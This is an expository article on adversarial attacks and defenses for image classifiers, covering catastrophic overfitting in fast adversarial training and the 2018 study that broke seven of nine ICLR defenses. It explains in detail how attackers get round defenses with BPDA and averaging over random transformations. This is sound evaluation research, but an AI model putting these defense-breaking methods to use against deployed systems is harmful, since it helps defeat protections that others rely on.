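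The adversarially trained network also produced examples that were weak against other networks. Its perturbations caused an error of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. Therefore, besides learning to recognize its own attack, the network had developed a gradient that was less useful for finding perturbations that fool networks in general.

### A random first step, and training on other models' attacks

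If the curvature is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, an attacker can escape it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, R+FGSM, does this in two moves:

x′ = x + α · r

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′))

Here r is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and they set α to half of ε. Like FGSM, the attack needs only one gradient. The table gives error rates in percent at ε = 16/256, with all three attacks aimed at the least likely class.

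| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |

Two gradient steps work best against the ordinary network, as expected. Against the adversarially trained network, the attack works better if the first step is random, so the network's gradient at the original image is a worse guide for that step than a random direction.

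Training on the stronger attack did not solve the problem. A digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues trained on R+FGSM examples correctly classified over 90% of such examples, but only 18.0% of examples from 20-step PGD.

Their own defense, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the attacks on other networks, which they train beforehand and then keep fixed. For each batch, they randomly choose either the network in training or one of the fixed networks and compute the attack on it. Perturbations from a fixed network don't depend on the weights being trained, so the network in training cannot weaken them and has to learn to resist them.

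The ensemble method reduced error on transferred attacks. For each network, Tramèr and colleagues took the worst result among 20 attacks computed on models not used in training. Inception v3's error fell from 40.8% with ordinary single-step adversarial training to 33.4% with the ensemble method, and the error of a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The larger network also ranked first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the models they were attacking.

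Ensemble training removed much of the gradient masking, but error rates stayed about the same against white-box attackers, who could use R+FGSM or many steps. On the two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3, the single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the many-step loss, up from 7%, and two gradient steps again beat a random step followed by one gradient step. Informative gradients are necessary for trusting a test, but they are not in themselves evidence of robustness, since these networks were still easy to fool.

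### Sudden collapse

By 2020 most researchers considered FGSM training useless and trained with PGD, which produced models that had stayed robust under later attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a small change could make FGSM training effective. They started the perturbation at a random point within the bound, took one gradient step, and clipped any pixel change that exceeded the bound. Tramèr and colleagues had started from a more restricted set of points and taken a shorter step.

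Wong and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. The accuracies are percentages.

| Start of the training attack | Step size | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
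| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD, for comparison | | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The best single-step run took 12 minutes, and the PGD run took 69. Wong and colleagues described the two methods as equally effective. That is true compared with earlier published PGD results, but in their own experiments PGD training was more than four percentage points better.

The robustness of the successful runs seems real. Wong and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and calculated their exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 with a method that proves whether an adversarial example exists, so no stronger attack can lower the results. Robust accuracy was 96.8% for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training.

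The runs that ended at 0.00% first became fairly robust, then lost all their robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training images). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. When they stopped training just before the collapse, the first network in the table kept a robust accuracy of 38.86%, though its accuracy on clean images was only 71.14%. To detect the collapse, they ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images after each epoch.

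In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. When catastrophic overfitting occurred, around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone who tested only with FGSM would have thought that the network had become twice as robust.

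They explained the collapse by a loss of local linearity. FGSM relies on the gradient staying much the same throughout the bound, and the more it varies, the worse FGSM does. They measured this variation by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

E[ cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ], with each entry of η drawn uniformly from −ε to ε

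It is 1 when the loss is linear within the bound. During the collapse, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

The collapse can also occur in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with perturbations of up to 10/255 in a network with a single layer of four filters. Each filter is a small pattern that the network compares with each patch of the image. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and its weights kept growing. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

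### What a random start contributes

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so a network might learn to resist only changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but pushing every pixel of the final perturbation to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the lack of intermediate values did no harm.

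Their own explanation was that a random start makes the perturbation smaller on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For a step of size α in an image with d pixel values, they showed that the average Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most

√d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

With Wong and colleagues' preferred step of 1.25ε, this comes to 0.89 · ε√d, which at ε = 8/255 is the length of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. With a step of 2ε, at which random-start training collapsed, it comes to ε√d, the length of a full plain FGSM step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255. With early stopping, the robust accuracy was 45.35%, against 45.60% for FGSM with a random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with a full step.

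A shorter step raises the perturbation bound at which catastrophic overfitting begins but does not prevent it. With a random start, training worked at bounds of up to 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy fell to zero. Training with two-step PGD also failed, at larger bounds.

Later work suggests that the perturbation's length only partly explains catastrophic overfitting. *Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, which adds random noise to the image as data augmentation before taking the FGSM step. The noise may exceed the bound, and N-FGSM doesn't clip the result. Even with noise no larger than ε and a step of ε, the perturbation is about 15% longer on average than plain FGSM's, yet N-FGSM is much more stable. A network trained on noisy images has to behave similarly across a neighbourhood of each image, which may keep the loss closer to linear there.

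Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, encourages linearity directly by adding a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 experiments even at 32/255 but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simplified GradAlign in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*. They first aligned the logits instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise on the image, so GradAlign and noise seem to work in much the same way.

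### Whether these are one phenomenon

In label leaking, the attacked images contain a clue to their own label. The degenerate minimum is a state of the network in which a single gradient step misses the changes that would fool it. Catastrophic overfitting happens during training, when a network loses robustness it had.

The collapse is best understood as a sudden move into the degenerate minimum. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the average loss under PGD before the collapse was at most 5% higher than under FGSM, so the single step was nearly optimal. Afterwards the network classified most images correctly under FGSM but none under PGD, as the second inequality describes. Kurakin and colleagues reported accuracy under many-step attacks only near the end of training, so it is unclear whether their networks also collapsed.

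A network can reach the degenerate minimum with or without label leaking. The network that Tramèr and colleagues examined had trained on an attack that did not use the true label, and its gradient had become a poor guide to which perturbations raise the loss. A poor gradient is not enough to explain the network that scored 88.7% on attacked images, because a useless perturbation would not have raised its accuracy. The perturbation must have helped that network, either by revealing the label or by lowering the loss.

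### Explanations since 2023

Most recent explanations attribute catastrophic overfitting mainly to information in the perturbation, which brings it closer to label leaking. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) found that during the collapse the network learns to recognize information about itself in the single-step perturbation, and that some of its channels specialize in this. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) reports that after the collapse, adding the perturbations of certain images to other images makes the network much more likely to give those other images the intended label. Its training method, LIET, removes this label information from the perturbations.

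Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a certain answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In their view, FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class, and the network overfits to it. They tested this on a ResNet-18 with a bound of 16/255 and a random start. Without modification, training ended with an accuracy of 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. When they added a term that favours perturbations unlike the average for their class, the collapse did not occur, and the network finished with 33.99% under ten-step PGD and 14.76% under AutoAttack.

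This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the supposed cause and the effect went away. However, Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations of different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse but overlapped almost completely after it, so any class-specific pattern must be faint. The added term may also have helped simply by making the perturbations more varied.

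Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks instead why training does not reverse the collapse in robustness. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of the weights. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44–46% throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

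The measurements are the most detailed yet of the collapse itself, but two points weaken the idea of an aimless drift. First, Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class well below 1, so even a perfect network would have a loss of about 1.4, compared with 2.3 for one that gives all ten classes equal probability. If Pan's figures include the smoothing, 7.5% is roughly a sixth of that range, which is not negligible. Second, Pan found that resetting the weights to their average does not save plain FGSM training, and attributes this to a persistent bias in its drift. One would expect such a bias if the collapsed state offered the network some advantage, such as a clue to the label.

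The accounts are compatible, because label information would explain what the network gains by collapsing, and a nearly flat training loss would explain why it does not recover. For networks trained with attacks that use the true label, current evidence is stronger for the label explanation than for the flat-loss explanation. The label explanation cannot cover every case, since the training attack in Tramèr and colleagues' example did not use the true label.

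*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated in a few input values. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely forgets features shared by several classes, which could equally be a result of the collapse or a cause of it. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against ℓ₀ Bounded Perturbations*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) observed a collapse when the bound limits the number of pixels that change, and attributed it to single-step attacks choosing the wrong pixels. This fits the broader view that training fails when its attack is far from the worst permitted change.

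### How well the remedies work

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained models with more than twenty methods under the same conditions. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 32 |
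| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 94 |
| LIET | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 43 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 117 |

N-FGSM gets nearly the same result as GradAlign in a third of the time, and LIET comes within half a percentage point of PGD training. These results are from AutoAttack, so masking is unlikely to explain them. However, Pan and Yao report each run at the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD on a separate set of images, which is why plain FGSM still scores 37.3% even though its training collapses. The table therefore shows how robust a network each method can produce if someone monitors the training, not how often the method fails.

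Monitoring requires a strong enough attack. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse, while ten-step PGD fooled the network on most images. Even 50 steps may not be enough. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25 percentage points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce those AutoAttack figures. In that case, the third run would have scored around 37% under 50-step PGD despite having almost no robustness.

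Pan's own remedy is to detect the collapse and undo it. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD. If accuracy has fallen more than eight percentage points below its best value, the program resets the weights to their running average. The result is sensitive to the timing of the reset. In one run, a threshold of eight points gave a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

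Pan combined the reset with a training loss that keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights. However, Pan calculates that a true failure rate as high as 53% could still produce four successes in four runs. In another run, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the images used for monitoring while robustness on the test images collapsed, so the reset would not have been triggered.

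## The 2018 study of nine ICLR defenses

Single-step adversarial training can mask the gradient because of what the network learns, but Athalye and colleagues studied defenses whose design spoils the gradient, often unintentionally. They took nine papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, and tried to break each defense under the conditions in which its paper had claimed robustness. Seven of the nine defenses relied on spoiled gradients.

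### Selection and method

The study covers papers that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. Athalye and colleagues left out two papers with provable guarantees, as well as Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training, which claimed security only against black-box attacks. They included one paper on detecting adversarial examples, although it did not propose a defense as such. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood adaptive attacks. In a talk, Athalye and colleagues credited such papers with a serious effort, since most devote about half their length to evaluation.

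The study tested each defense under the threat model in its own paper, including the perturbation bound. For randomized defenses, the attacker knew the distribution of the random values but not the values themselves. Larger perturbations would often have made the attacks easy, but such attacks would not have contradicted the papers' claims.

If a defense's paper used both MNIST and a harder dataset, the study tested the defense only on the harder one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it attacked the entire test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, it attacked 1,000 random images and aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, because confusing similar classes, such as German shepherd and Doberman, means little. It used PGD for ℓ∞ bounds and the Carlini-Wagner attack for ℓ₂, with 100 to 10,000 steps, depending on how many the attack needed to converge.

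Athalye and colleagues counted a defense as completely broken if attacks within the defense's own perturbation bound reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. They set no numerical threshold, but the highest accuracy among the defenses they counted as completely broken was 9%. For randomized defenses, they also tried a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeded only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs.

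### Three ways to spoil a gradient by design

Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the design makes unavoidable, as opposed to masking that a network learns in training. They distinguish three types:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. The defense may contain an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or it may be numerically unstable.
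- **Stochastic gradients** vary with the defense's own randomness, either in the network or in a random change to the input. An attacker who computes the gradient from a single random draw gets a poor estimate of the average.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** usually come from a defense that runs a network many times and feeds each output into the next run. The gradient then passes through what amounts to an extremely deep network. If each of 100 steps halves it, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each doubles it, it grows by as much.

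The first definition also covers differentiable operations whose gradient does not lead to a high loss overall. Taken literally, this would include the degenerate minimum of single-step training, so obfuscated gradients differ from other masking in their cause, not in what the attacker sees. Defensive distillation is a borderline case, since training enlarges the logits but does so because the design changes the temperature.

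In their talk, Athalye and colleagues answered "No" to the question of whether obfuscated gradients were just gradient masking, arguing that seven of nine papers would not then have relied on them. But by their own definition, obfuscated gradients are a kind of gradient masking. Their answer makes more sense if they meant that researchers already knew masking was a fault but had not recognized it in these forms.

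### The results

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. The input transformations compress, crop or rebuild the image, and another defense resizes and pads it at random. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen neurons. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN replace the input with a more typical image, using a generative model trained to produce images like those in the training set. The ℓ₂ bounds in the table are root-mean-square changes per pixel value.

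| Defense | Dataset | Bound | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Shattered | 0 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ₂) | Shattered | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Shattered | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Stochastic | 0.1 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Stochastic | 0 |
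| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Vanishing or exploding | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ₂) | Vanishing or exploding | 55 |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | None found | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | None found | 15 |

The attacks completely circumvented six of the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients and partly circumvented the seventh, Defense-GAN. The values in the last column cannot be used to rank the defenses, because the datasets differ in difficulty and the bounds differ in size.

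The figure for stochastic activation pruning is a later correction. The study reported 0%, but Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that the study had attacked a weakened version of the defense. The original defense averages the network's output over several random runs, and Carlini left out this step when he rewrote the defense. He then had to double another setting to match the published accuracy on clean images, which should have alerted him to the mistake. The 2018 attack fails against the correct version, but a new attack reduces accuracy to 0.1%, so the study's conclusion about the defense still holds. Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because the code for both papers was public.

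### A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality

The detector came from Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is a measure of how many dimensions the data fill around a given point. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight, so the dimension shows in how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. The estimate from the k nearest neighbours is

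LID(x) = −1 / ( (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) )

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7. At distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 they give 12.5, because in many dimensions most of the volume lies near the edge.

Ma and colleagues expected ordinary images to lie close to a surface with few dimensions. An adversarial perturbation can alter every pixel, so it should push the image off this surface and raise its LID. Their detector compares the input with 100 ordinary training images, computes an LID at each layer of the classifier, and uses logistic regression to decide whether the input is adversarial. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUC of 98.94%. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random adversarial example than to a random harmless image.

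They also tried to evade the detector by adding the LID to the loss that the attack minimizes. On 1,000 images from each of three datasets, this attack never succeeded. Even when the detector used only one layer, the attack failed on at least 95.7% of images.

Athalye and colleagues concluded from this result that the attack was not working properly, because an attack with no limit on the size of the change should eventually succeed. They blamed the gradient of the LID, which indicates how to change the distances to the image's current neighbours. As the image moves, other images become its neighbours, and the gradient does not account for this.

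Their own attack ignored the detector and targeted only the classifier, but it aimed for high-confidence examples, as Carlini and Wagner had done against distillation. With perturbations bounded by 0.015, accuracy fell to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the adversarial examples as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images. The table gives 5% accuracy under a larger bound, which is hard to reconcile with this result because a larger bound cannot help the defender. Either figure means the defense has very little robustness.

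Ma and colleagues had trained their detector on examples that barely crossed the boundary, and had left other confidence levels to future work. They had described their main goal as characterizing adversarial examples, not offering a pure defense. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested whether training on more confident examples would improve detection. They trained and tested detectors on the same attack at the same confidence κ. On CIFAR-10, the detectors caught 89% of Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0, 65% at κ = 10 and 40% at κ = 40. Training on a mixture of confidence levels reduced the rate at κ = 0 to 45% and barely helped at κ = 40.

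The AUC at κ = 40 was still 83%, so the LID carries some information. But a high LID seems to be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property of all adversarial examples, a possibility Athalye and colleagues had raised. The poor gradient explains why Ma and colleagues failed to evade their own detector, but it did not protect the detector even from an attacker who didn't know the detector existed.

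### The two defenses that stood

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for PGD adversarial training. They thought that this training does not obfuscate gradients, because their gradient-based attacks succeeded on some images and because Mądry and colleagues had run all the tests for masking that the study recommends.

The first reason is weak by itself, because a partly masked gradient would also let some attacks through. The second is better, though passing a list of tests is not proof. PGD-trained networks later held up under AutoAttack as well, including its gradient-free part, which supports the judgment. In the study, the defense still left more than half of the images open to attack at a perturbation size of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues added that others had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training against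 ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

Cascade adversarial training aims for robustness to many-step attacks with less computation. It first trains one network adversarially and computes many-step examples on it. It then trains a second network on these examples and on single-step examples computed against the second network. An added penalty keeps the second network's internal representations of a clean image and its attacked version close together.

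The 15% accuracy in the table matches the result that *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* itself reports for a Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack covered only 100 images, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points. PGD adversarial training keeps accuracy over 70% at the same bound. The cascade paper's claim held up mainly because it was modest. The same network scored 42.5% under a simpler many-step attack, and a stronger attack could have refuted a claim based on that result alone.

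The paper's transfer tests also show no sign of masking. Adversarial examples computed in many steps on other networks left the cascade network with at least 63.9% accuracy, even with a bound four times as large. The network's own gradient was therefore much more useful for attacking it than other networks' gradients.

### What a failed attack proves

Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker can refute a claim of robustness with one working attack, but a defender can't prove the claim with any number of failed attacks, because a better attack may exist. Only the two papers with provable guarantees avoid this problem.

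For the same reason, the study's attacks on the broken defenses are conclusive if they targeted the right version of each defense, while its verdict on the two survivors is provisional. Athalye and colleagues attacked the wrong version of stochastic activation pruning. In their talk, they presented PGD adversarial training as a challenge for others to break.

Athalye and colleagues do not require an evaluation to rule out all future attacks, which no experiment can do. In a second talk, they described the purpose of an evaluation as trying to show that the defense is wrong, and failing. A failed attack is therefore stronger evidence for a defense if the attacker tried hard and was competent. Designers are badly placed to judge how well they have attacked their own defenses, which is a good argument for having other people re-evaluate published defenses.

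### Objections about what the attacker may know

Some researchers had explained in advance why a stronger attack on their defense would not work. Those who proposed the input transformations had failed to break them with white-box attacks, and credited this largely to randomness that the attacker cannot see. Those who proposed random resizing and padding considered only attacks over small sets of random patterns, and dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues accepted that the attacker cannot know the random values in advance, but an attacker who knows their distribution can average over random draws of their own. This attack reduced the accuracy of both defenses to 0%.

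Image quilting, one of the input transformations, rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that it may be stronger if the attacker does not know exactly how it works. That may well be true, but the study tested a different claim. Athalye and colleagues allow a defender to keep some things secret, such as the weights, but argue that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries to the model. An attacker can learn most of the other details from the paper that describes the defense.

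The amount of computation an attack needs is a weaker ground for objecting to it. Athalye and colleagues see no point in limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps. In a longer version of the paper, they say they would consider counting added computation as security only if the attacker's work grew exponentially faster than the time the defended model needs to classify an image. None of the defenses they broke came close, since those defenses added only seconds to the attack.

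The study's most substantial gap is its treatment of combined defenses. Several of the papers proposed using their defense together with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the defense alone. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues admitted that they had usually not tested such combinations, and that they had broken the parts of some defenses only separately. They argued that several weak defenses rarely make a strong one unless there is a reason to think that each covers the others' weaknesses. They also found that adding a defense to adversarial training sometimes made the network less robust than adversarial training alone. These are reasons to expect whoever proposes a combination to show that it works, but they do not show that the untested combinations fail.

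## Thermometer encoding, input transformations and spiking networks: replacing a missing derivative

Thermometer encoding and input transformations, two of the nine defenses in the 2018 study, put an operation without a usable derivative between the image and the classifier. Athalye and colleagues broke both by keeping the operation but using the derivative of a smoother one to compute the gradient. Attacks on spiking neural networks also substitute a derivative, because the neurons have no usable one, and the choice of substitute can change a network's measured robustness by 50 percentage points.

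### Thermometer encoding

Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, wanted to make networks less linear, because Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on near-linear behaviour. The first layer of an ordinary network multiplies each pixel value by a weight, so its response to that pixel is a straight line. Thermometer encoding turns the pixel value x into a row of l ones and zeros:

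τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

With ten levels, 0.66 is encoded as 1111110000 because it exceeds the levels from 0.1 to 0.6 but not 0.7 or higher. Each entry has its own weight, so the response can rise or fall by a different amount at each level.

Every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 has this encoding, so the derivative of each entry is zero almost everywhere, as with the classifier that rounds its input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the encoding may be informative, but the chain rule multiplies it by zero when computing the gradient with respect to the pixel.

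Adversarial examples are still possible. With ten levels and ε = 0.031, an attacker can't change the encoding of a pixel at 0.66, but can push a pixel at 0.68 past 0.7. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attacker could push more than half of them across a level.

Since PGD had no gradient to follow, Buckman et al. wrote their own attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over the encoded inputs instead of the pixels. They used seven steps of it for adversarial training. They reported that this raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST.

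Athalye and colleagues pointed out a warning sign in the thermometer encoding paper's own results. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network and transferred to the thermometer-encoded one cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at about 80%. As in Papernot and colleagues' tests, the attacker who knew less did better, so the white-box attack must have been poor. A better attack later cut the accuracy to 30%, so the transfer test had revealed only part of the white-box attack's weakness.

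### Backward pass differentiable approximation

That better attack used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Its simplest form applies to defenses that place a preprocessor g in front of an existing classifier f, so that the defended classifier computes f(g(x)). Ordinary images have to stay recognizable, so g(x) ≈ x. A function that roughly returns its input has, on average, a slope of about 1, even if its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A staircase is flat on each step but still climbs. The attacker can therefore use the derivative of the identity function:

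∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs the preprocessor on the image x̂, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and applies the resulting step to x̂. This is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013 as a way to pass gradients through neurons that lack a useful derivative.

The rounding classifier also illustrates BPDA if it computes a smooth score after rounding. The input 0.55 rounds down to 0.5, where the score has a positive slope. BPDA passes this slope back unchanged, so PGD increases the input in steps of 0.01. The classifier's answer stays the same for four steps and changes to "high" at the fifth, when the input reaches 0.60.

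Not every defense roughly returns its input. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns one number into ten. The general procedure covers such cases:

1. Find the layer that has no usable derivative, and choose a differentiable function that gives similar outputs.
2. Run the network forward with the real layer and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient backwards as usual, but at that layer use the derivative of the differentiable function.
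4. Take a PGD step and return to step 2.

If several layers lack a derivative, each gets its own differentiable approximation. The procedure also works for a layer that is differentiable but has a misleading derivative.

The replacement applies only to the backward pass because the derivatives of the later layers depend on the inputs those layers receive. Keeping the real layer in the forward pass lets the attacker compute these derivatives at values the defended network produces, and check at every step whether the attack has succeeded. An attacker who used the replacement in both passes would be attacking a different network and hoping that the result transfers. Athalye and colleagues found that doing so was many times less effective against thermometer encoding, and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which rebuilds the image with a generative model.

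### The attack on thermometer encoding

For each entry of the encoding, Athalye and colleagues chose a clipped linear function:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For x = 0.66 and ten levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding them up gives the true encoding, 1111110000. The study describes rounding down, which would give ten zeros. This looks like a slip, and it does not affect the attack, because the forward pass uses the real encoding. The derivative of τ̂ is 1 for each nonzero entry and 0 for the others, so the gradient for a pixel is the sum of the loss's derivatives with respect to the nonzero entries.

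For example, a pixel at 0.68 is also encoded as 1111110000. Suppose the loss has derivatives of 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with respect to the first six entries, and 0.4 with respect to the seventh. The true gradient at the pixel is zero, but BPDA gives 0.8, so the attacker raises the pixel. Just above 0.7, the seventh entry switches on and the loss goes up.

The step was in the right direction partly by luck. Only the seventh entry changed, but the sum did not include its derivative. If that derivative had been −0.4, the same step would have lowered the loss. BPDA works here to the extent that neighbouring levels affect the network in similar ways. This is likely in most cases, because neighbouring pixel values represent nearly the same intensity.

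The example also suggests why using the stand-in in both passes does so badly. The network would receive 0.58, 0.48, 0.38 and so on, but it was trained only on ones and zeros.

The table gives the robust accuracy of the thermometer-encoded networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, in percent.

| Training | LS-PGA | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 0 |
| Adversarial, with LS-PGA | 80 | 30 |

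With ordinary training, accuracy fell to 1% at half this bound, so the encoding alone gave no measurable protection. The second network kept some robustness, but less than PGD adversarial training gives alone. The study reports 47% accuracy for adversarial training alone in one place and 50% in another, so adding the encoding lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points.

Athalye and colleagues blame the training attack. Learning to resist LS-PGA, a weak attack, had not prepared the network for a stronger one. Single-step adversarial training fails in a similar way. If they are right, a thermometer-encoded network trained on BPDA examples might do as well as ordinary adversarial training. The results don't rule this out, but they give no reason to expect the network to do better, since the encoding contributed nothing when used alone.

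### Input transformations

Chuan Guo and co-authors proposed to transform an image before classifying it, in the hope of destroying the perturbation. The study examined five transformations:

| Transformation | Effect on the image | How the attack gets a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Enlarges a random part | Average over random draws |
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels | BPDA with the identity |
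| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variation minimization | Drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly | BPDA and averaging |
| Image quilting | Rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images | BPDA and averaging |

Expectation over transformation (EOT), the standard way to handle randomness in a defense, averages over the defense's random draws. EOT is enough for cropping and rescaling because that transformation is differentiable once the random choices are fixed.

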